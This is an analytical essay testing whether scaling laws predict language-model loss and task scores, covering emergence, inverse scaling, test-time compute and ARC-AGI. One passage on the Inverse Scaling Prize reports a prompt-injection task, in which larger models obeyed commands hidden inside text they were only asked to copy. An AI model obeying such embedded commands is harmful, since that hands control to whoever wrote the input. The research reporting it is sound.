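A curve can predict well even if nobody knows its exponent precisely. The exponent is uncertain partly because its estimate depends on the loss floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reanalyzes six models from the Pythia family, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor changed the estimated exponent by nearly a factor of two and the squared error by almost a factor of ten. The paper adds that the familiar straight line on a logarithmic plot of loss should be a curve.

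*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found the same sensitivity in data on loss and compute. The exponent was about 0.048 with a low assumed floor and about 0.074 with a high one. Ten times the compute closes 10 percent of the gap to the floor under the lower exponent and 16 percent under the higher one. No single power law fitted these data well, and the one the researchers tried predicted higher losses than the largest models achieved. A formula with two power-law terms, one for a steep early phase and one for a gradual later phase, fitted better and gave a floor of 0.11 nats, compared with 1.04 for the single power law.

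*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies the Rashomon effect to scaling laws. Statisticians use this term when very different models fit the same data about equally well. The paper also cites work by Czech and colleagues (2026) on systematic biases in Hoffmann's valley method, so the replication may not be the last correction.

Scarce data adds another complication, because developers may have to reuse text instead of collecting more. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a law for both situations and tests it by fitting only the smaller models and predicting the loss of the larger ones. The typical error was about 5 to 8 percent of the loss whichever models went into the fit, even though one of the law's exponents varied between fits. According to the text, this exponent stayed within 0.03 of its final value once the fit included models of 60 million parameters. But the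 paper's table gives it as 0.35 in two fits and 0.49 in a third, and those cannot all be within 0.03 of the same number.

A close fit within the measured range can also be misleading. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with a revised one on several collections of training runs. On one collection, the older formula accounted for 99.5 percent of the variation, but its error on the most distant predictions was about three times its error within the range. When the researchers fitted only a restricted subset of the runs, the older formula's error on distant predictions was about six times that of the revised formula (9.8 against 1.6). With the full set, their errors were nearly equal.

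*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains why predictions become less certain the further they extrapolate. An error in the exponent has the same effect with each tenfold increase in compute, so the margin of error widens steadily, and uncertainty about the loss floor widens it more. The paper recommends holding back some of the medium-sized runs to check the fit before spending a large budget on it. Such checks are warranted, since *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce and those based on small models unreliable.

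Some fitted scaling laws give absurd predictions when extrapolated far enough. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) studies what happens when developers take a trained model, sometimes enlarge it, and train it further. The longer the original training, the less the additional training helps. In the fitted law, the exponent for additional data shrinks with the logarithm of the amount of original data. With enough original data the exponent becomes negative, which would mean that more training makes the model worse. The researchers expect the law to break down well before then. The law also implies that models with less original training eventually overtake those with more, but the researchers did not observe this even at about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

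Anyone testing the loss version should commit to a predicted loss for a particular model, with a margin of error, rather than to an exponent. Two teams can disagree about the exponent and still both predict the next model's loss correctly.

### Gwern's extrapolation, with the units checked

The best-known informal use of these curves is in Gwern's essay of 2020. Gwern took the formula for the GPT-3 models, 2.57 × C^−0.048, with C in petaflop/s-days. At GPT-3's 3,640 it gives

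2.57 × 3,640^−0.048 ≈ 1.73

and at a thousand times that compute it gives about 1.24. Gwern put GPT-2's loss at 3.3 and concluded that GPT-3 had roughly halved it.

The 3.3 is in bits, but the formula gives the loss in nats. Gwern calculated the 3.3 as the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10. Henighan and colleagues list the same law in another form, (C / 3.47 × 10⁸)^−0.048, and state that the loss is in nats per token. In nats, GPT-2's loss is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for model size also gives 2.30 nats for a model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, which confirms the conversion.

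| Model | Loss in nats per token | Loss in bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| GPT-3, from the formula | 1.73 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, from the formula | 1.24 | 1.80 |

GPT-3 therefore cut the loss by about 25 percent, not 50. The correction helps Gwern's argument. With the units corrected, the next thousandfold increase would cut the loss by 28 percent, which is slightly more in percentage terms than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did, whereas in the original version it would bring a smaller improvement. If a 25 percent cut was enough to produce GPT-3's surprising abilities, it was reasonable to be excited about another cut of that size.

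The missing floor is a more serious problem. With the best split between parameters and data, Besiroglu and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 1.99 nats at GPT-3's compute and 1.87 at a thousand times that. The loss falls by only 6 percent, although that would close about 70 percent of the remaining gap to the floor. These losses can't be compared directly with Gwern's, because the text and the tokens were different. But the difference between this 6 percent and Gwern's 28 percent shows how much a long extrapolation can depend on a floor that nobody could measure in 2020.

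Gwern also estimated in a footnote, while calling the extrapolation irresponsible, that matching human prediction would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. This assumed that GPT-3's loss was twice a human's, which would put human loss at about 0.86 nats per token. Elsewhere in the essay, Gwern puts human loss at about 0.7 bits per character. At 4.3 characters per token, as in Kaplan and colleagues' web text, that is about 2.1 nats per token, which would be worse than GPT-3's 1.73. The human figure comes from different text, so this doesn't prove that GPT-3 predicted text better than people do, but it leaves the 2.2 million estimate with very little support.

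### What "diminishing returns" should mean

In the post *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern argues that the returns to scaling were always diminishing, so saying that scaling has "hit diminishing returns" should mean that a model did worse than the known power law predicted. People often say it instead when a new model improves on the last one by less than they had hoped.

The formula for the GPT-3 models predicts that three successive tenfold increases in compute will lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.55, 1.39 and 1.24 nats. The gains shrink from 0.18 to 0.16 to 0.15, though each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Measuring exactly these losses would confirm the law. A loss of 1.65 instead of 1.55 after the first increase would be evidence against it, provided that the training had no fault. A loss figure, such as those that laboratories disclosed in 2026, cannot confirm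 or refute the law unless the laboratory also says what loss it had expected.

Gwern's definition works only if nobody refits the curve after each disappointing result. It also leaves open how much a reduction in loss matters, and a small one may matter a lot. When Henighan and colleagues trained their image models further to classify pictures, larger models kept making fewer mistakes, even at sizes where the original loss had almost stopped falling.

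## Tests of whether scale predicts performance on tasks

Predicting a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. Testing the task version of the hypothesis requires predicting scores on specific tests, and these change less regularly with scale than loss does. On some tests, models do no better than guessing until a larger one suddenly does well, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have wrongly predicted that the larger one would fail.

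### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such jumps in 2022. On a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² operations of training compute. Google's LaMDA models did not improve sharply on the same problems until about 10²³ operations. The scale at which an ability appears therefore depends on the model family, and Wei and colleagues noted that better training data might lower it.

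Wei and colleagues' most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's design or training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM then scored above chance without any such change, using about eight times GPT-3's compute, so the reply that GPT-3 was too small was correct here. But Wei and colleagues found the threshold in results that were already published, so this was not a successful forecast.

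### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has n tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability pⁿ, while the expected number of wrong tokens is n(1 − p). The table applies these formulas to ten-token answers from an invented family of models. The loss on each token falls to a third with every tenfold increase in compute, and p = e^(−loss).

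| Training compute | Loss per token, in nats | Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens, out of 10 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.20 | 30% | 7.0 | 0.0006% |
| 10²¹ | 0.40 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 10²² | 0.13 | 88% | 1.2 | 26% |
| 10²³ | 0.044 | 96% | 0.4 | 64% |

The number of wrong tokens falls at every step, but scores on a test that counts only perfect answers barely rise until 10²². A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because with 50 questions the second model would score exactly zero about 40 percent of the time.

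Multiple-choice tests can also hide progress, because a model usually gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. On a question with two options, a model that raises the right option's probability from 40 to 49 percent still gets no credit, but it gets full credit at 51 percent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers in the same outputs, the jumps turned into steady improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also looked at the jumps other researchers had identified in BIG-bench, the large collection of tests that Marcus cited against Alexander. More than 92 percent of those jumps appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple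 choice.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the models' loss on the correct answers was already improving while their scores were still near chance. They added that one could not tell from this at what scale the scores would rise.

A jump caused by strict scoring can still matter a great deal to users, since a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. The metric argument undermines only the claim that the jump was unpredictable. Someone who had measured the loss per token in the table's three smaller models could have predicted the 64 percent.

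### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Some jumps have other causes. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. A model one layer short lacks the ability even under lenient scoring. The problem is artificial, but it shows that a real threshold is possible.

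Chance differences between training runs can also look like a threshold in scale. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. It then tested them on longer problems than they had trained on, including longer additions. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad. As the models grew, performance rose smoothly for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others. Frontier laboratories rarely repeat their largest runs, so a jump between two of their models may be partly due to their random seeds.

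The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps in performance but not others. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling but don't eliminate it.

Sudden gains in individual skills are compatible with a smooth loss curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supposes that a model learns each skill all at once, starting with the ones it needs most often. If the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), then the loss of a model that has learned the first n skills exceeds the floor by an amount proportional to n^−α, which is a power law.

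"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tests whether abrupt gains on individual tasks can produce a smooth fall in average loss. It uses a dataset of 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of bits held an odd or even number of ones. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly. The results were more mixed in real language models, where the loss on a few tokens dropped at one particular model size but the loss on most improved at several sizes.

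### Predicting a score in two steps

Many forecasters now go from compute to a score by way of loss. They first fit a scaling law to the loss on the correct answers to a test, which small models improve on even while their scores are near zero. They then fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into accuracy. A common form is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(k(L − M)))

where L is the loss on the answers, M is the loss at which accuracy reaches one half, and k sets how steep the curve is. Meta used a two-step method of this kind for its Llama 3 models.

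*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) tested the method on larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The average errors were 3.8 and 4.2 percentage points, respectively. On four tests the predictions were within 2 points, but on two sets of science questions the models did better than predicted. Predicting accuracy from the number of parameters and tokens, without the intermediate loss, gave average errors of more than 30 points.

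Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, came to the opposite conclusion about direct prediction. They ran 130 experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and twelve benchmarks. They fitted the negative logarithm of accuracy, adjusted for guessing, as a power law in compute. For models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit, the average error was about 2 points. They argue that predicting in two steps compounds the errors of each step.

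The studies probably disagree largely because they used different formulas and ranges of models. Krajewski and colleagues' basic law covers only models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while the models in the ladder study were trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded from the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. That is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but it removes the region where a sudden jump would be hardest to predict.

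### When no amount of compute helps

The two-step method also gives a condition under which scaling fails on a task while the loss version remains true. Loss can't fall below its floor, E, so if the steep part of the S-shaped curve lies well below E, the model will never reach it.

An invented model family has a loss on the answers with a floor of 0.50 nats, and its gap above the floor shrinks by 30 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. The table compares this family's results on an easier task, with M at 0.80, and a harder one, with M at 0.20. Both tasks have k at 10 and, for simplicity, the same losses.

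| Training compute | Loss on the answers, in nats | Accuracy on the easier task | Accuracy on the harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.50 | 0.1% | Under 0.01% |
| 10²² | 0.99 | 13% | 0.04% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.74 | 65% | 0.4% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.62 | 86% | 1.5% |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 95% | 4.7% |

A skeptic who says that scaling will never solve a particular task could be making this claim, which is much more specific than "scaling will never be enough". An optimist who replies that the model is too small would be right about the easier task and wrong about the harder one. A test with a few hundred questions could not distinguish the two tasks at 10²⁰ operations.

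The condition is hard to check in advance because the floor is uncertain and M is difficult to estimate until some model's performance has started to rise. A floor 0.13 nats lower, the size of Besiroglu and colleagues' correction to Hoffmann's general loss floor, would raise the ceiling on the harder task from about 5 to about 15 percent. The floor also depends on the training data, the type of model and how the questions are posed. A task that is out of reach for one family of models may become solvable when developers change the data or let the model write out its reasoning. Solving it that way would not show that more compute alone was enough.

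On the steep part of the curve, a small error in the predicted loss produces a large error in the predicted accuracy. At 10²³ operations, the predicted loss is 0.84 nats and the predicted accuracy on the easier task is 39 percent. If the true loss is 0.05 nats (about 6 percent) lower, accuracy is 52 percent, 13 points above the forecast.

### GPT-4 on coding problems

The best-known prediction of a task score from compute is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI registered the forecast before training finished and used only information available before training started. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report's chart shows an accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. Predictions for the other groups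 were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

The method works because a model that usually fails a problem may still solve it occasionally. Suppose the average negative logarithm of the pass rate is 4 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 2 percent, and that it halves with each tenfold increase in compute. After a thousandfold increase it is 0.5, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 61 percent. The power law predicts this rise, though it might look emergent to someone who saw only the small model's 2 percent.

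Like the forecast of GPT-4's loss, this forecast was risky. But OpenAI could fit the law only to problems that every small model in the fit solved at least once, given enough attempts. The forecast therefore supports the claim that larger models more reliably solve problems that small models solve only occasionally. It isn't evidence about problems that small models never solve, where a new ability would appear.

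### Observational scaling laws

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* avoids the cost of training a new family of models by using ones that other people have already trained. Its method has three parts:

1. The researchers collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and compressed them into three summary numbers, which captured about 97 percent of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80 percent by itself.
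2. Within each family, this general score rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Some families got much more ability from the same compute than others.
3. An S-shaped curve linked the three numbers to performance on a harder task.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted most of its curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (about 8 × 10²² operations) and tested them on 30 stronger models. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. When so many models were plotted, the apparent jumps in performance became steep but smooth curves. Curves fitted to the weaker models often predicted where performance would start to rise sharply.

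The researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024. That September, they checked the formulas against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and found that they extrapolated well.

However, these formulas require the new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, so the model must already exist. To forecast performance from scale, a developer would also have to predict those scores from compute within one model family, and errors in those predictions would carry over into the forecast.

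### How many tasks behave

Successful forecasts may mislead if researchers prefer tasks that scale neatly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from another team's experiments and found that only 18 (39 percent) followed a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

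The 39 percent are the tasks that fitted one simple formula in one set of experiments. Scale may still have helped on some of the other 61 percent. A sudden breakthrough, for example, is an improvement, and an S-shaped curve might have described it well.

A more worrying problem for the task version is that trends changed easily with the experimental setup. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a predictable trend in the other, where the questions had a different number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. On a test of conversational questions, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

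These are auxiliary assumptions of the kind that Duhem described, and a forecaster has to specify them beforehand. More encouragingly, *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have similar abilities, even when their size and architecture differ. A forecast for a model trained on a new mixture of data can't rely on this finding.

Lourie and colleagues said that better methods might overcome the problem, and all three soon helped develop one. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict accuracy on 66 tasks without assuming any particular curve. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. The network needs a model's accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens as input, so it can predict how a trend will continue but can't forecast a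 model's accuracy from its compute budget alone.

### Forecasting from models that score near zero

Performance is hardest to predict on a test that all the small models fail. Marin, an open research project, faced this problem with its Delphi family of language models. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that a preregistered forecast predicted the loss of the largest model, trained with 10²³ operations, to within 0.2 percent from runs that used at most a three-hundredth of that compute. But models trained with fewer than about 10²¹ operations scored near chance on several benchmarks. Marin also made two-step forecasts for three tests and had to fit the second step to other developers' models. Marin's summary reports the error for the loss forecast but not for the test forecasts.

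The largest Delphi model scored 25.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prediction from an ordinary S-shaped curve, fitted to the scores of models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, was off by 13 points. Adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier by a controlled amount. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of tokens. With enough help, even small models get some answers right, and accuracy rises smoothly with both the amount of help and the model's size. The researchers fit one formula to all of these results, then set the help to zero to predict accuracy without it. On Delphi, they used models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's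 compute and predicted its score to within 3 points. Across five families of models and three benchmarks, the median prediction error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

The gain is largest when there is very little data for fitting an ordinary curve. For the Qwen2.5 family, a curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted that a larger model would score nearly 100 percent on a difficult mathematics competition, but it scored 12 percent. The hinted forecast was off by 3 percentage points.

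These tests were retrospective, since the large models already existed. The results also depend on careful measurement. The average error on Delphi was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several training runs at most sizes, but 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each size. The method also needs a correct worked solution for every problem, so it can't forecast success on a problem that nobody has solved.

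### What people predicted beforehand

The strongest test is to predict a result before it exists. Fitting a formula to smaller models and then checking it on the largest ones, which have already been trained, is a weaker test, because researchers can still try several formulas and report the one that predicts best.

| Claim | When its authors fixed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pass rates for GPT-4 on HumanEval | Before training ended | Accurate for most groups of problems, too high for the easiest |
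| Formulas in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* | Before the release of the 20 newer models | Accurate, given the models' other benchmark scores |
| OpenAI's suggestion that Word in Context might need a different design | Before PaLM | PaLM scored above chance without it |
| Zhang and colleagues' limits on attainable scores | After the results, but fitted only to earlier models | Mostly stable over time, but not in mathematical reasoning |
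| Krajewski and colleagues' direct law | After the results, with the largest runs held back | Average error of about 2 points |
| Ordinary S-shaped curve for Delphi on GSM8K | After the results, with the largest models held back | Missed by 12 to 13 points |
| van Adrichem and colleagues' hinted law for Delphi on GSM8K | After the results, with the largest models held back | Within 3 points |
| Wei and colleagues' thresholds for emergent abilities | After the results | Not a prediction |

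The two successful advance predictions support a restricted task version, in which performance on some tests is predictable when weaker models already show measurable ability on them. OpenAI's forecast shows that this can work across a thousandfold increase in compute. In both cases, the researchers chose the tasks themselves, and Lourie and colleagues' results suggest that predictions for an arbitrary list of tasks would have been less accurate.

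The version about new abilities has not had a comparable test. The emergent tasks in the observational study were on Wei and colleagues' list because some large model could already do them. Hinting might help predict success on tasks that every existing model fails, but van Adrichem and colleagues' main comparison left out cases in which every model in a family scored zero.

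## Tasks on which larger models did not do better

Models seem to do worse on some tasks as they get larger, a pattern called inverse scaling. This can't refute the loss version of the scaling hypothesis, which concerns only average loss. But it refutes the careless form of the task version, that larger models do better at everything. A decline that persisted at every affordable scale would also be evidence that some abilities need more than compute.

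### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a 2022 contest that offered up to $250,000 in prizes for tasks on which larger models did not do better. Entrants submitted at least 300 test questions, an argument that the task mattered, and a graph of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. The organizers then ran the questions on other models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, to catch questions that exploited a quirk of GPT-3. The models' training compute ranged from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations.

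Reviewers considered how steep the decline was, how many model families showed it, and whether the task was important and the result surprising. They also asked whether the questions covered the whole task and whether someone who rebuilt it from its description would see the same decline. Surge AI's workers answered a sample of questions from each winning task and agreed with the official answers at least 98 percent of the time. The check was needed because anyone can produce inverse scaling by swapping the right and wrong answers on an ordinary test.

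Eleven of the 99 entries won third prizes. None won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, often because they did not show convincingly that the failure would matter in real use.

The table lists the winners. Its last column gives the trend that *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports for Google's PaLM models. The largest PaLM model used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. "U-shaped" means that performance fell with size and then rose again.

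| Task | What the model must do | Proposed cause | Trend in PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistakes | Strong prior | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | End a famous saying with a different word | Strong prior | U-shaped |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol, such as π = 462 | Strong prior | Worse |
| Prompt Injection | Copy or capitalize a sentence without obeying a command in it | Strong prior | Worse |
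| Modus Tollens | Accept that "not P" follows from "if P then Q" and "not Q" | Unwanted imitation | U-shaped |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Distractor task | Worse |
| NeQA | Answer questions that contain "not" | Distractor task | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Distractor task | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that would help answer a question | Distractor task | Worse |
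| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its result | Misleading examples | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples that mostly share one answer | Misleading examples | Better |

A strong prior is something the model learned so well in training that it overrides the prompt. When the prompt asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow", larger models are more likely to prefer "fonder". Unwanted imitation means copying human errors, such as the mistakes people often make with modus tollens. A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the real one. For example, when asked what a beagle is not a type of, a model that knows beagles are dogs but overlooks the "not" will answer "dog". The last cause is correct examples in the prompt that happen to suggest the wrong rule.

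### How a score can fall and then rise

Hindsight Neglect shows how this last cause works. The prompt contains ten solved examples about bets, followed by a new one. David has a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and a 6 percent chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. Did he make the right decision? The expected value of the bet is

0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70

so the answer is no. But in all ten examples the good bets won money and the bad bets lost it. A model could get every example right just by checking who made money, and that rule gives the wrong answer for David.

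Suppose a model applies the true rule to a share t of the questions, follows the distractor on a share d, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

t + (1 − t − d) / 2

A small model that can use neither rule scores 50 percent. In an invented example, a larger model with t = 0.1 and d = 0.7 scores 20 percent, and an even larger one with t = 0.9 and d = 0.1 scores 90 percent. A researcher who tested only the first two models would see a steep decline and might expect it to continue.

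Scores on Hindsight Neglect started near chance and fell below it at around 10²² training operations. Accuracy on the same task fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, then rose to 100 percent in GPT-4. Wei and colleagues suggest that distractors explain U-shaped trends in general, where performance falls and then rises with scale, but they call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

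### What was left of the eleven

With PaLM, only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. However, PaLM came in only four sizes, so some of the upturns may depend on a single model. A U-shaped trend also doesn't mean the model has solved the task. On Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, the largest PaLM still did worse than a much smaller one.

GPT-4 did well on Into the Unknown, one of the four tasks on which performance had still declined with PaLM, and had mixed results on Pattern Match Suppression. But it did worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap, which counts as U-shaped. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, so nobody outside the company can say how much of these differences was due to scale.

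Performance on Prompt Injection followed an inverted U. Models improved up to about 10²¹ training operations as they learned to copy the input, then got worse because they became better at following instructions and began to obey commands hidden in the input. McKenzie and colleagues thought this weakness was likely to persist with scale, but that developers could reduce it by marking which parts of a prompt are instructions.

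The correct answer to every question in the Modus Tollens task was "Yes", so a model that always answered "Yes" would score 100 percent without using any logic. The small models' near-perfect scores are therefore poor evidence that they had an ability the larger models lacked.

Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, all four remaining downward trends became U-shaped or flat. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, performance on Into the Unknown and Pattern Match Suppression rose steadily with size. It also rose on Redefine, but only because the smaller models did worse than before. A commenter on the organizers' announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, reported that changing "following sentences" to "following inputs" in one instruction fixed a model's behavior.

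The contest therefore weakened the task version's claim that performance rises predictably more than its claim that performance rises at all. As models grew, performance on some tasks went from falling to rising and on others from rising to falling, and nobody could say beforehand at what scale the change would come.

### Dips in current image models

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for inverse scaling in standard tests of models that take both images and text. They compared smaller and larger models within four families, 19 models in all, on hundreds of subtasks. They counted a comparison as inverse scaling when the smaller model got at least five more questions right on a subtask with at least 20 questions. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 percent.

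The strongest case was a jigsaw task, on which a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters scored 84 percent and one with 30 billion scored 60 percent. The larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so its size is somewhat misleading, but a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters at once also scored 22 points lower than the small one. On thirteen subtasks, larger models did worse in at least three of the four model families, which makes it harder to attribute the pattern to one developer's mistake.

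Luck probably explains many of the other cases. If two models are equally good and exactly one is right on each of 40 questions, the smaller model will lead by five or more about 21 percent of the time. Only 133 of the 375 cases were statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Models in the same family can also differ in their training data and other details.

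Of the affected curves, 87 percent moved both up and down as the models grew, rather than falling steadily. These results are good evidence that larger models in a family are not always better at everything, but much weaker evidence that any of these abilities keeps declining as models grow by several orders of magnitude.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Developers can also scale up how much a model reasons before it answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one task, they tell the model that it has an apple and an orange, add up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and ask how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85 to 90 percent with long reasoning. When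 the distractors were snippets of Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80 percent. As its reasoning budget grew, OpenAI's o3 remained stable on the questions with probabilities and improved on those with Python code.

Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this.

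In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning length by asking the model for different amounts of reasoning, and separately by collecting five answers to each question and comparing the shorter ones with the longer. The most striking result, a fall in DeepSeek R1's accuracy from 70 to 30 percent, came only from the second method. A commenter on the researchers' online summary of the same title objected that a confused model may both write more and make more mistakes, so the length might not be causing the errors.

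This objection is strong against the second method but weaker against the first, where the researchers chose the budgets and Claude Opus 4 also got worse. *Re²* (2026) supports the objection. It compared 128 answers to each problem and found that the longer ones were less accurate, typically because the model had made a serious mistake early on and could not recover.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the second method. Without distractors, longer answers were worse on two benchmarks and better on two others. With distractors, longer answers were worse for every model and benchmark, though confusion could again explain part of this. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that more inference compute improved performance overall, but that models would have done better still if they had stopped at their first correct answer. This rule can't be used in practice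 because it requires knowing which answer is correct. According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length matters mainly on questions that a model sometimes gets right, and has little effect on the easiest and hardest ones.

Training can also reduce the problem. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models whose answers to questions about sound got worse, or no better, with longer reasoning. When the researchers rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, longer reasoning helped up to a point.

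These findings concern the task version of the scaling hypothesis as applied to inference compute, and they don't show that larger models reason worse. Gema and colleagues found no decline with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, and very little on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. The failures that come with model size therefore seem to have different causes from those that come with longer reasoning.

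### The ARC-AGI tests

A score that stays near zero can also look like a barrier to scaling. The best-known example is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

For years, larger models barely improved on ARC. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o 5 percent in 2024. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that GPT-4.5, a much larger model, reached about 10 percent, while people score above 95. The post *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast* discusses a 2024 podcast in which Chollet doubted that methods based on language models and scaling would solve ARC, but called the question empirical.

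That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much inference compute. Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. But o3 was not simply a larger GPT-4o, since OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason at length and had included ARC's public training puzzles in its training data.

ARC Prize, which Chollet cofounded to run the tests, then released two harder versions. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, ARC Prize (2025), the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz quoted the 70.3 percent figure from ARC Prize in November 2026.

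| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
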